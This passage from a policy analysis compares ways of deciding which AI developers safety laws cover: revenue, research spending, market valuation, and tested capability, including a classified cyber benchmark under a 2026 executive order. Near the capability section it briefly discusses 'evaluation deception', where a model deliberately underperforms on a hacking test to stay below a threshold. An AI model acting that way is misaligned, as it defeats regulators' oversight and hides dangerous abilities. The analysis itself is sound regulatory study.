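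A modest difference in one year's growth can move the start of the duties by a full year. If the run rate had grown less than about fivefold in 2024 to reach the same $1 billion, revenue for that year would have been above $500 million and the duties would have begun on January 1, 2025.

If a measure of capability doubles every four months, it increases eightfold in a year. A developer could be exempt when its models are fairly weak and still be exempt a year later, when they are eight times as capable by that measure. It would have the basic reporting duties throughout, but the law would not require it to have a safety framework, though it might already publish one voluntarily, as Anthropic did.

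A revenue floor exempts a successful company only briefly. At the same ninefold annual growth, revenue rises from $100 million to $500 million in about nine months. For such a company, California's fivefold increase in the threshold may matter less than the decision to measure revenue by calendar year. The exemption lasts much longer for a developer that grows slowly or has nothing to sell.

### What research spending adds

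A research-spending test covers developers that build advanced models before they earn much from them, such as the new laboratory in the first table. Investors have given very high valuations to some real laboratories with no revenue. The test also covers developers that give their models away or use their best model only inside the company. In all of these cases, sales can stay low while the models become more dangerous. Developers also have to spend on research before it produces results, and revenue comes only after those results.

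However, this advantage can disappear if a law also requires revenue. Under the US House of Representatives bill, a large frontier developer must have both $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue, so the new laboratory would escape the heavier duties until its revenue passed that level. Anthropic's formula would cover the laboratory because it requires a developer to meet only one of its thresholds, for either revenue or research spending.

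The bill is better designed on timing. On the first day of every month, it applies the spending threshold to the total for the preceding 36 months. A laboratory that starts spending $100 million a month reaches $1 billion after ten months. If its revenue is also high enough, it must publish a safety framework within 90 days of qualifying or within a year of the law's enactment, whichever is later. Because the period is long, a laboratory that spent $1.2 billion in one year and then stopped would remain above the spending threshold for about two more years.

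Research spending is harder to measure than revenue, partly because accounting rules can spread a cost over several years. A developer that pays $900 million for processors might record $180 million a year for five years. The US House of Representatives bill avoids this problem by counting amounts "paid or incurred", even if the company spreads them out in its accounts.

It is also hard to decide which costs belong to research. If processors that cost $900 million spend 60% of their time on training and 40% answering customers' requests, the developer could argue for counting $540 million, while a regulator might want to count the full amount. The bill counts spending "attributable to" AI development, but its definition gives no method for dividing shared costs. Salaries are also hard to divide when an engineer works on both a new model and a customer's product.

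The bill's definition also includes spending on security and evaluation. This makes the total simpler to calculate, but a developer with $990 million in other AI costs would cross the $1 billion threshold by spending $10 million on protecting its weights. Excluding safety work, as Casper and colleagues propose for both cost and compute, would again tempt developers to relabel ordinary work as safety work. With a threshold this high, few companies would be close enough for either incentive to matter much.

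Spending on AI research is also hard for outsiders to check. Listed companies publish their total research spending, but at a company like Amazon much of that goes to work unrelated to frontier models. The AI share is usually an internal estimate, and unlisted laboratories may publish nothing. A regulator would need the power to demand records, and probably an auditor to examine how the company divided its costs. Total revenue is much easier to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities. This helps explain why legislatures keep choosing it, even though it is a weaker guide to what a developer is building.

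## Market capitalisation and private valuation

A listed company's market capitalisation is even easier to find than its revenue, and it changes every trading day. An unlisted company has no share price, so its private valuation comes from its latest funding round. If an investor buys 5% of a laboratory for $1 billion, its private valuation is $20 billion, even though the other 95% was not sold.

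Revenue measures what customers have already paid, while market value is an estimate of future profits, so a company with no sales can be worth a great deal. Suppose investors think a laboratory has a one-in-five chance of being worth $200 billion in five years and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value in five years is $40 billion. If investors want a return of 15% a year for waiting and taking the risk, they will pay about $20 billion today (40 ÷ 1.15^5). If they would accept 10%, they will pay about $25 billion, although nothing about the laboratory has changed. At a 15% return, they would also pay about $20 billion for a one-in-fifty chance of $2 trillion, so a regulator cannot tell from the price how powerful investors expect the laboratory's models to become.

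A valuation test can cover a developer well before a revenue test does. Press reports put OpenAI's 2022 revenue below $50 million. In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, the press reported that it was in talks to sell shares at a valuation of about $29 billion. A test requiring $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year would have exempted OpenAI throughout 2023, while a $20 billion valuation test would have covered it as soon as the sale went through.

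### The Digital Markets Act

The main legal precedent comes from competition law. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper must meet three requirements, and the act presumes that a company meets each one if it passes certain numerical tests.

| Requirement | Numerical tests |
|---|---|
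| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
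| An entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers met in each of the last three financial years |

A company can meet the financial test through either turnover or market value, but it must also pass all the other tests. The act counts only turnover in the EU, but it counts market value worldwide. For unlisted companies it uses an "equivalent fair market value", so the regulator need not use the price from the last funding round.

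A company that passes the tests must notify the European Commission within two months. The Commission has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it, and the company then has six months to comply. The company can argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper even though it passes the tests. The Commission can also designate a company that does not pass them, after an investigation that may take market capitalisation into account.

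The three-year user test removes much of the early warning that market value could provide. A company worth €200 billion in its first year would not trigger the presumption until its service had met the user threshold for three years. To act sooner, the Commission would have to investigate and find that the company would foreseeably gain an entrenched position in the near future.

### ByteDance and its Chinese business

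The Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022 and ByteDance was worth far more than €75 billion, but its EU turnover had been below €7.5 billion in each of the previous three years. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, ByteDance was the only gatekeeper at the time that had not met the turnover test.

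ByteDance challenged the decision without disputing the figures. It argued that its worldwide value was a poor measure of its importance in Europe, because most of that value came from China. Many of its Asian services were not available in the EU, and TikTok's EU revenue was less than 5% of the group's total.

The EU General Court dismissed the challenge in July 2024. Its judgment, *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), explains why the act has two financial tests. High EU turnover shows that a company already earns money from its users there. A high market value together with many EU users shows that it could soon do so. The court found the source of that value irrelevant, since nothing stopped ByteDance from using wealth created in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. ByteDance could have tried to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, but TikTok's rapid growth in the EU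 suggested otherwise.

The EU General Court found that the Commission had made one legal error by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. Low turnover alone could not rebut the presumption, because the regulation would then cover only companies that met both financial tests, instead of either one. But combined with other evidence, it might help show that a company's EU presence was limited. The error did not change the outcome because ByteDance's other arguments had failed. The court also held that raising doubts about the presumption is not enough to rebut it, and that a company must make it highly plausible that the presumption is wrong.

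ByteDance also described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet. *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (Kroet, 2024) reports that the court said this had been true in 2018, but that TikTok had quickly consolidated its position. ByteDance's lawyers returned to the argument on appeal in May 2026, saying that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers, according to Courthouse News. The Commission replied that regulators had to act before such companies became untouchable. On October 15, 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended that it rule against ByteDance. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to the Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

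### A market-value test that American senators dropped

The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2023), a bill to stop large platforms from favouring their own products, had a much higher threshold. Unless regulators had designated it, a platform had to meet three conditions before the bill would cover it:

- at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 monthly business users in the United States;
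- an owner with more than $550 billion in annual US sales, or with an average market capitalisation above $550 billion during any 180-day period in the previous two years, or at least a billion monthly users worldwide;
- the power to cut businesses off from their customers or from tools they need.

Hardly any company sells $550 billion of goods and services in the United States in a year, so in practice the second condition depended on market value and worldwide users. The bill would have raised the dollar amounts with consumer prices, but share prices can rise much faster. If shares gained 7% a year and consumer prices 2.5%, the threshold would fall by about a third relative to share prices over ten years, and the bill would gradually cover relatively less important companies.

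In February 2022, before Congress had voted on a market-value threshold, the value of Facebook's owner, Meta, fell below $600 billion. The Cato Institute, a think tank sceptical of antitrust law, pointed out that this was below the threshold in some earlier bills. Senators had just added a billion users as an alternative criterion, according to PYMNTS's *Meta's Market Cap Crash Could Help to Dodge US Antitrust Bill*. By late October 2022 Meta was worth $263 billion, down from almost $900 billion a year earlier. According to the Cato Institute's *Meta's Stock Collapse Shows How Arbitrary Thresholds Make Bad Antitrust Law*, its average value had been below $550 billion in every 180-day period since March.

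Meta would still have been covered because of its number of users and because the bill looked back two years. Cato nevertheless took the fall in Meta's market value as evidence that the thresholds were arbitrary and that investors did not believe Meta had an entrenched monopoly. This is a reasonable argument in competition law, where expected profits are some evidence of market power, but it is limited because investors can turn against a company's spending plans while its customers depend on it as much as before.

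The newest version of the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), introduced on June 10, has no market-value test. It covers a platform if its owner averaged at least $175 billion in annual revenue over two financial years and the platform reaches either at least 34% of Americans over the age of 12 or at least 34% of households as paying subscribers. The sponsors' fact sheet, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, sets out the new tests but does not explain the change.

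### A share price that crosses the threshold repeatedly

Suppose a law covers AI developers worth more than $100 billion. A hypothetical company's value averaged $40 billion and then $50 billion in the two years before the table begins.

| Year | Value on December 31 | Average for the year | Average for the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 | $115 billion: covered | $90 billion | $67 billion |
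| 3 | $95 billion | $130 billion: covered | $93 billion |
| 4 | $105 billion: covered | $85 billion | $102 billion: covered |
| 5 | $130 billion: covered | $120 billion: covered | $112 billion: covered |

If the law uses the value on December 31, the company becomes covered in year 2, exempt in year 3 and covered again in year 4. A one-year average prevents a few unusual days from deciding its status, but the company still changes status three times. With a three-year average, it changes only once. Both the regulator and a company that has hired people to run a safety programme need that stability.

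However, the three-year average covers the company a year later than the one-year average does, and the delay is longer for a new laboratory. If a laboratory is worth $120 billion from its first day, and the years before it existed count as zero, its three-year average is $40 billion after one year and $80 billion after two. The law would cover it only after the third year. Market value is attractive mainly because it can identify a company early, and a long average removes most of that advantage.

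Coverage would work better if it began quickly and ended slowly. The financial test in the Digital Markets Act works roughly this way. A company needs a high average value for only one year, and its designation then continues until the Commission repeals it. The Commission must review each designation at least every three years, but a fall in the share price does not automatically end the company's duties. Under such a rule, the company in the table would be covered from year 3 and would probably stay covered through year 4. The 2023 American bill had a similar effect, because one high 180-day average would count for as long as it remained within the two-year period.

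### Laboratories without a reliable price

An unlisted laboratory's valuation looks steadier than a share price only because nobody updates it between funding rounds. Suppose a laboratory raises money at a valuation of $60 billion in January and $180 billion in October, and the threshold is $75 billion. If its value grew at a constant rate, it passed the threshold in late February, about seven months before the October round showed this. A valuation can also be too high, because a laboratory that last raised money during a boom keeps its old valuation after investors have lost confidence in it.

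A regulator could look for more recent evidence of a company's value. Employees sometimes sell shares between funding rounds, and American companies that grant stock options usually obtain an independent appraisal at least once a year for tax purposes. An appraisal can differ sharply from the published valuation because investors in funding rounds often buy shares with special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold at a low price. If an investor pays $2 billion for 4% of a laboratory, the implied valuation is $50 billion. But if the other 96% consists of ordinary shares worth 30% less each, the whole company is worth about $36 billion.

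The value of a listed company can also depend on which shares are counted. Some listed companies have a second class of shares, held by the founders, that does not trade. If a company has a billion traded shares at $60 and another 500 million that do not trade, its value is $60 billion or $90 billion, depending on whether the second class counts. A law should specify that untraded shares are included.

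Developers are probably less likely to deliberately understate their valuation than their user numbers. A developer could avoid setting a new valuation by borrowing, or by raising money that converts into shares at a price set later. But a high valuation helps it recruit staff and lets it give up less of the company for each dollar it raises, so most founders would lose more from a low valuation than they would save by avoiding a safety law.

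Some developers have no valuation. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had taken no money from outside investors. High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder, had paid for its work. To value DeepSeek, an appraiser would have had to estimate the future profits of a company that gave its models away. A later sale of shares to outsiders can supply a price, but a law that relied on such a sale could not have been applied to DeepSeek when R1 came out.

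State-backed and non-profit laboratories may never have a market valuation. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, and Ai2, an American non-profit, both train foundation models, but neither has shares that investors can buy. If a non-profit controls a commercial subsidiary, a law could count the subsidiary's value. Otherwise the regulator would have to use a spending test based on the laboratory's budget.

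### Economic power and the means to build dangerous systems

The argument for using market value in a safety law is that it indicates what a company can afford to do next. In ByteDance's case, the Commission said the €75 billion test was meant to capture financial capacity, including access to financial markets and the ability to buy innovative companies. These resources also matter for building powerful AI.

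Safe Superintelligence is an example of a developer that a revenue test would miss. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Investors reportedly valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. At that valuation, selling another 5% of the company would raise $1.6 billion, enough to rent the computation for about 23 training runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices.

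The Digital Markets Act's threshold of €75 billion would have missed it as well. A threshold low enough to cover it, such as $25 billion, would on its own also cover hundreds of banks, drug companies and retailers. Even a threshold ten times higher would not separate AI developers from other companies. The Cato Institute observed that in October 2022 Meta was worth about as much as Home Depot, the home-improvement chain.

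A compute test would exclude the shops, as California's does. But it would also exclude Safe Superintelligence unless the company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders do not know whether it has.

The court's reasoning about ByteDance does not apply well to a conglomerate. ByteDance could spend Chinese profits on TikTok in Europe, where TikTok already had more than 100 million users. An industrial group worth $300 billion could likewise spend its profits on frontier models, but its value is not evidence that it intends to. If the group does train a frontier model, its total value shows that it can pay for audits and risk assessments, even if its AI division accounts for only 1% of that value. Counting only the division's value would require an appraisal, because the division is not traded separately.

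A fall in market value is also a weaker reason to lift duties from an AI developer than from a platform under competition law. If a platform loses 70% of its value, a competition regulator has some reason to think that its power is weakening. An AI developer that loses as much still has models with the same capabilities, and their weights are just as attractive to thieves. The developer may even cut its security staff to save money, so a law that ended its duties at that point might do so when they are most needed.

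For these reasons, market value suits competition law better than safety law. Neither the four enacted laws on advanced AI nor the federal FRONTIER Act use it to decide which developers to cover. Even the highest tier in the US House of Representatives bill, for developers that licensed independent organisations must assess, is defined by more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development costs over 36 months.

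Market value could supplement revenue as a criterion. For example, California could apply its heavier duties to any frontier developer with $500 million in revenue or a value of $20 billion. This would cover a rich laboratory that trained a frontier model before selling anything. A research-spending test would identify such a laboratory more directly, and it would also work for non-profits and state laboratories. But spending is usually confidential, while the press often reports a valuation within days of a funding round, before the laboratory has spent the money. A regulator could use these reports to decide which companies to ask about their training plans, without making valuation a legal threshold.

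## Demonstrated capability

A capability threshold covers a developer based on what its model can do, such as how many computers it can break into on a practice network, whereas revenue, research spending and market value show what the developer could afford to build. Someone has to test the model before the threshold can be applied, and two competent testers can get very different results.

### Three uses of a capability threshold

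A legislature can use a capability threshold to decide which developers have legal duties, which is the use this section covers. A developer can use one in its own safety policy to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and either can use one to judge whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable. These uses are easy to confuse because the same test score can appear in all three.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that in theory the last decision should rest on the risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The table shows how the three decisions might look for a model that is good at hacking.

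| Decision | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover this developer? | Its model completes half of a set of cyberattack tasks | The developer has legal duties |
| Does the model need more safeguards? | The same score | The developer limits access to customers it has checked |
| Is the risk acceptable? | Release adds more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack | The developer does not release the model |

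A test score is not enough to determine whether a model's risk is acceptable, because the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get it, and how well prepared their targets are. Suppose 50 criminal groups can use a model, and it raises each group's yearly chance of causing a billion-dollar attack by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is about 1 in 200 a year, five times the limit in the table. If the developer restricts access so that only five of the groups can use the model, the added risk falls to about 1 in 2,000, which makes the release acceptable even though the model's score is the same.

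Numerical estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) adds that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes may give only a very broad range.

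A coverage threshold can be less precise than a threshold for acceptable risk because it decides only which developers must examine the risk. If the law covers a model that turns out to be safe enough to release, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas an error about acceptable risk could allow the release of a dangerous model.

### The executive order of June 2026

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, regulators had not yet used capability thresholds. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that bases coverage on one. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which provides for four steps:

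1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with help from other agencies, develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also determine the score at which a model should count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
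3. The director of the NSA makes the decision, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

Participation is voluntary for developers. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models, so designation cannot stop a release, unlike a government order against a single model.

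Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order set the access period at 90 days instead of 30, and that an unsigned draft would have made the arrangement mandatory. The article links the order to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers that April.

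The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and a capability threshold can miss dangers that its test does not measure. A model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the state laws count such help as a catastrophic risk.

### What is known of the August framework

The administration met its August 1 deadline but did not publish the result. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified. The framework, which sets out how developers take part, is not classified, but the White House declined to release it or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

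There is a good case for keeping the test secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that secrecy prevents hostile governments from working out which attacks American agencies can detect. In a related argument, a Semafor opinion column suggests that the test's main purpose is to give the government early notice of new hacking abilities. The government could use that knowledge for attack and defence, so it has a reason to keep the results private. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test.

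Hickok objects mainly that nobody outside the process can check it. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Smaller companies and researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, adds that the public had no opportunity to comment on the criteria, though it usually does when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also expects foreign developers to hesitate before giving models to an American intelligence agency.

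Keeping the framework secret may also favour large companies. According to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the administration previewed the framework with selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up that wants to cooperate may not know how, while its biggest competitors have already read the procedure. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

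Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its role in choosing early partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. A secret threshold would make it harder to prove that officials had treated a company unfairly.

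These objections are much stronger against hiding the framework than against hiding the benchmark. The government could explain how to apply, how long a decision takes and, in general terms, which abilities count, while keeping the test tasks secret. Publishing much more would lose some of the benefit of secrecy, because an exact threshold would reveal to an adversary what American officials regard as dangerous.

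The White House had still not published the framework in early October, when Democrats in Congress pressed it for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Two other federal initiatives have not supplied the missing details. Officials later met the companies that had signed the separate White House accord on AI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists deadlines for audits and board reviews but does not mention the classified threshold. A second executive order, dated September 29, gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition.

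### Testing a model to find out whether it needs testing

A developer can calculate its revenue or training compute from its own records, but it has to test a model to learn its capability score. This makes a capability threshold circular. If a law requires tests only for models with a dangerous ability, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires the test.

The classified benchmark makes the problem worse because, as Ropes & Gray notes, developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. To find out, they have to ask, and the order does not require them to. The order works best for a developer that already suspects its model would qualify and wants to cooperate. A developer that never asks could have an equally dangerous model that the NSA has not examined.

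A cheap first filter would reduce the problem. Training compute is the usual suggestion, but a short, automated capability test can also serve. Suppose developers release 200 foundation models in a year, of which 10 have a dangerous hacking ability. A full expert test costs $2 million per model and always finds the ability when it is present. A quick test to select models for the full test costs $20,000 per model. With a high cutoff score, the quick test catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. With a lower cutoff, it catches all 10 but wrongly flags 30% of the others.

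| Method | Models that get the full test | Dangerous models found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 200 | 10 | $400 million |
| Quick test, referral at a high score | 28 | 9 | $60 million |
| Quick test, referral at a lower score | 67 | 10 | $138 million |

In this invented case, finding the last dangerous model costs another $78 million. That is probably worth paying if the model could help somebody carry out an attack that does a billion dollars of damage. The quick test should err toward referring too many models, because the full test can correct a false alarm but is never run on a model that the quick test has cleared.

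Someone still has to run the filter. One option is to make developers assess themselves, just as people have to work out their income before they know whether they owe tax. A law could require every developer of a foundation model to run a published test, keep the results, and report any score above the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that capability-based coverage would lead developers to avoid looking for dangers, since finding one would bring legal duties. A duty to test mostly answers this objection, because a developer that did not look would be breaking the law, though it could still look carelessly. The duty also cannot work with the NSA's benchmark, because developers are not allowed to see it and so cannot run it. The government would have to publish a less sensitive version for self-assessment and keep the classified one for models that score highly on the published version.

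Outside experts with security clearance could also do the testing. Liu (2026), in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision.

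The proposal would make the results more credible, but it would not by itself identify which developers should apply. It would also lengthen a process that allows at most 30 days of access.

The state can test models already on the market instead of waiting for an application. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would write the Center for Data Innovation's proposed definition, already tests some models and works with some developers voluntarily. Anyone can buy access to a released commercial model or download an open one, so testers could examine foreign models and those of developers that refuse to cooperate.

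However, this kind of testing starts late. If it takes six weeks and the model has open weights, thousands of people may have copies by the time the state reports a dangerous ability. A commercial model is easier to withdraw but harder to test, because its safeguards may block the testers' requests and hide what it could do if someone got around them. The developer would need to provide a version without them. A model that a company uses only internally would never enter the programme.

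A workable law would probably combine self-assessment before release with state testing afterwards. Developers would know that the state might later repeat their test, and a large difference between the two results would be a reason to investigate. The state would still have to rely on developers' honesty about internal models, unless it had a right to inspect them.

### One model, several scores

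Even a mandatory test run by experts may not give a clear answer. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours) and said that the figures were not robust.

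The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A law that covered models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol on one estimate and cover it on the other two.

Long time horizons are hard to measure because the estimate depends on a curve fitted to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks, which makes its odds of success 4 to 1. If the odds halve each time task length doubles, the model has even odds at 32 hours. If they fall by a third with each doubling, it has even odds at about 86 hours. Both curves give the same success rate for eight-hour tasks, so a test with few longer tasks cannot show which is right.

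Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that manages a model's memory and connects it to tools. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

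A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness, so a threshold of 80% would cover Astra with one harness and exempt it with the other. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous abilities, but scores on hacking tests also vary with the harness. To compare two models fairly, a tester should use the same harness for both, and the foundation treats its standard result as the comparable one. To learn how much damage a model could do, a tester should use the best harness that a capable attacker could obtain.

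Harnesses also keep improving after a model's release. A model might score 45% in January and 55% in June because an unrelated company has published a better harness for it. If the threshold is 50%, the developer becomes subject to the law without having changed anything. A legislature could decide each model's status once, at release, but that status would not reflect later increases in what people can do with the model. It could instead require periodic tests, but this would leave developers uncertain about their duties.

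Chance also affects test scores. A model that completes 20 of 50 hacking tasks scores 40%, but its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. If it completed 400 of 1,000, the range would be about 37% to 43%. Realistic hacking tasks are expensive to build, so a regulator may have closer to 50 than to 1,000.

Raman and colleagues advise setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty. If officials want to cover every model that can complete half of a set of tasks, and think a test may understate a model's ability by up to 15 percentage points, they should set the legal threshold at 35%. The law will then cover some models that cannot complete half of the tasks. This seems reasonable when the duty is to write a risk assessment, but less so when the duty is expensive.

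A developer may gain from a low score if a high one brings legal duties. It can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model too little time, using a basic harness, or no longer looking for better instructions once the score is comfortably below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could similarly encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a deliberately weak test from an honest one by an inexperienced team.

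Developers can also have an incentive to score well. A developer that sells security software may want to advertise how many vulnerabilities its model can find, and impressive results help it attract investors and staff. Commercial pressure may therefore keep scores high on well-known public tests, but it has much less effect on classified tests, whose results a company may not be free to advertise.

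The model itself may also make test results unreliable. Raman and colleagues devote a case study to *evaluation deception*, in which a model behaves differently because it is being tested. A model that deliberately did badly on a hacking test could stay below a legal threshold even if its developer had tried hard to measure its ability. Training compute and revenue avoid this problem because the model cannot influence either.

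### An absolute or a relative threshold

A capability threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a typical hospital's network without help, and covers every model that has it. A relative threshold covers models close to the best available at the time. These correspond to Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier", as a level of risk and as the cutting edge.

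The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a provider that contests its status has to show that its model is less capable than those models. This comparison does not directly test whether the weaker model can still do something dangerous.

Mike Sexton's proposal for Third Way, an American think tank, is also mainly relative. Sexton defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable models at a given time, and in May 2026 he listed seven, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. He wants Congress to let experts change the threshold as more capable models appear, and to allow models to be designated for their capabilities in coordination with CAISI. Such a list can quickly become outdated, as OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September.

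The Center for Data Innovation's proposal combines the two approaches. Michelle Lopes Maldonado wants a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, which suggests an absolute threshold. But the Center also wants the category to stay limited to a relatively small number of models and to change as capabilities and efficiency improve. These aims are compatible only while few models have dangerous capabilities. If forty did, CAISI would have to either cover all forty or exempt some it knows to be dangerous.

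A model can leave a relative definition without becoming safer. Suppose regulators score models from 0 to 100 on their ability to break into the networks of small hospitals, in tests that use the same software those hospitals run. The relative rule covers any model that scores at least 80% as high as the best model. The absolute rule covers any model that scores at least 50. A developer releases a model that scores 60 in January 2027 and never changes it.

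| Date | Best model's score | Score needed under the relative rule | The unchanged model's score | Relative rule | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 65 | 52 | 60 | Covered | Covered |
| July 2027 | 80 | 64 | 60 | Exempt | Covered |
| January 2028 | 95 | 76 | 60 | Exempt | Covered |

By July the relative rule no longer covers the model, but only because other companies have built better ones. If the hospitals still use the same software and the same criminals still want to attack them, the model is as dangerous as it was in January. The relative rule would never cover a new model released in January 2028 with a score of 62, although it would be more dangerous than one that the law regulated a year earlier.

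Supporters of a relative rule can reply that a model's danger depends on which other models are available. Defenders can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would exploit with an older one, so an attack that worked in January might fail by July. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals and similar organisations obtain AI tools to find and repair such weaknesses. Criminals who can use the newer model also have less reason to use the older one.

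The reply is sound if defenders make the repairs and the newer models are just as easy to misuse. But a small hospital with one computer technician may not install an update for months. And if the law requires strict security for the best models but no longer for the old one, thieves may prefer the old one because its developer guards it less carefully. The reply is even weaker for biological weapons, since a population takes longer to build immunity than a company takes to update its software.

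An absolute threshold avoids this problem but could cover many more developers over time. If only four developers have models that score above 50 in January 2027, and others learn to build such models cheaply, the number could be forty a year later. These might include university projects and small companies that cannot afford to comply with heavy duties. All forty would have models with the dangerous ability, so the law would not be over-inclusive in the usual sense. But a regulator with staff for four developers could not supervise forty. It would have to hire more people, lighten the duties or give some developers little attention.

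The NSA's threshold could be absolute or relative. The order requires agencies to develop and maintain the benchmark, which would let them raise or lower the threshold. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and leave out cheaper software. If that is correct, the rule will in practice be close to a relative one, and the government could miss a cheap or foreign model that is as good at hacking as the models it was worried about in June.

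A relative rule also has to specify which models count when officials identify the best one. Sexton's list includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but not Claude Mythos Preview, although he mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because of their hacking ability. Suppose the best public model scores 70 and a restricted one scores 90. Under an 80% rule, the threshold is 56 if only public models count and 72 if the restricted one also counts. A model scoring 60 would be exempt only in the second case, and its developer might have no way of knowing that the restricted model existed.

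## Combining criteria

Every criterion misses some dangerous developers and covers some harmless ones, so most laws and bills use at least two. *Cumulative* tests, joined by "and", cover only developers that meet all of them, while *alternative* tests, joined by "or", cover any developer that meets at least one. *Tiers* give light duties to developers that meet an easy test and add heavier duties for those that meet a harder one. *Scoring* turns each measurement into points and compares the total with a threshold, so a high result on one measure can offset a low one on another.

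The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised California's policy working group to combine compute thresholds with tiers, exemptions and multiple definitions.

### Twenty developers, six of them dangerous

Suppose a country has 20 AI developers, and 6 of them have models that could contribute to a catastrophe. A real regulator would not know which 6. A compute test covers 5 of the dangerous developers and 5 harmless ones, while a revenue test covers 4 dangerous developers and 3 harmless ones. Both tests cover the same 3 dangerous developers and the same 2 harmless ones.

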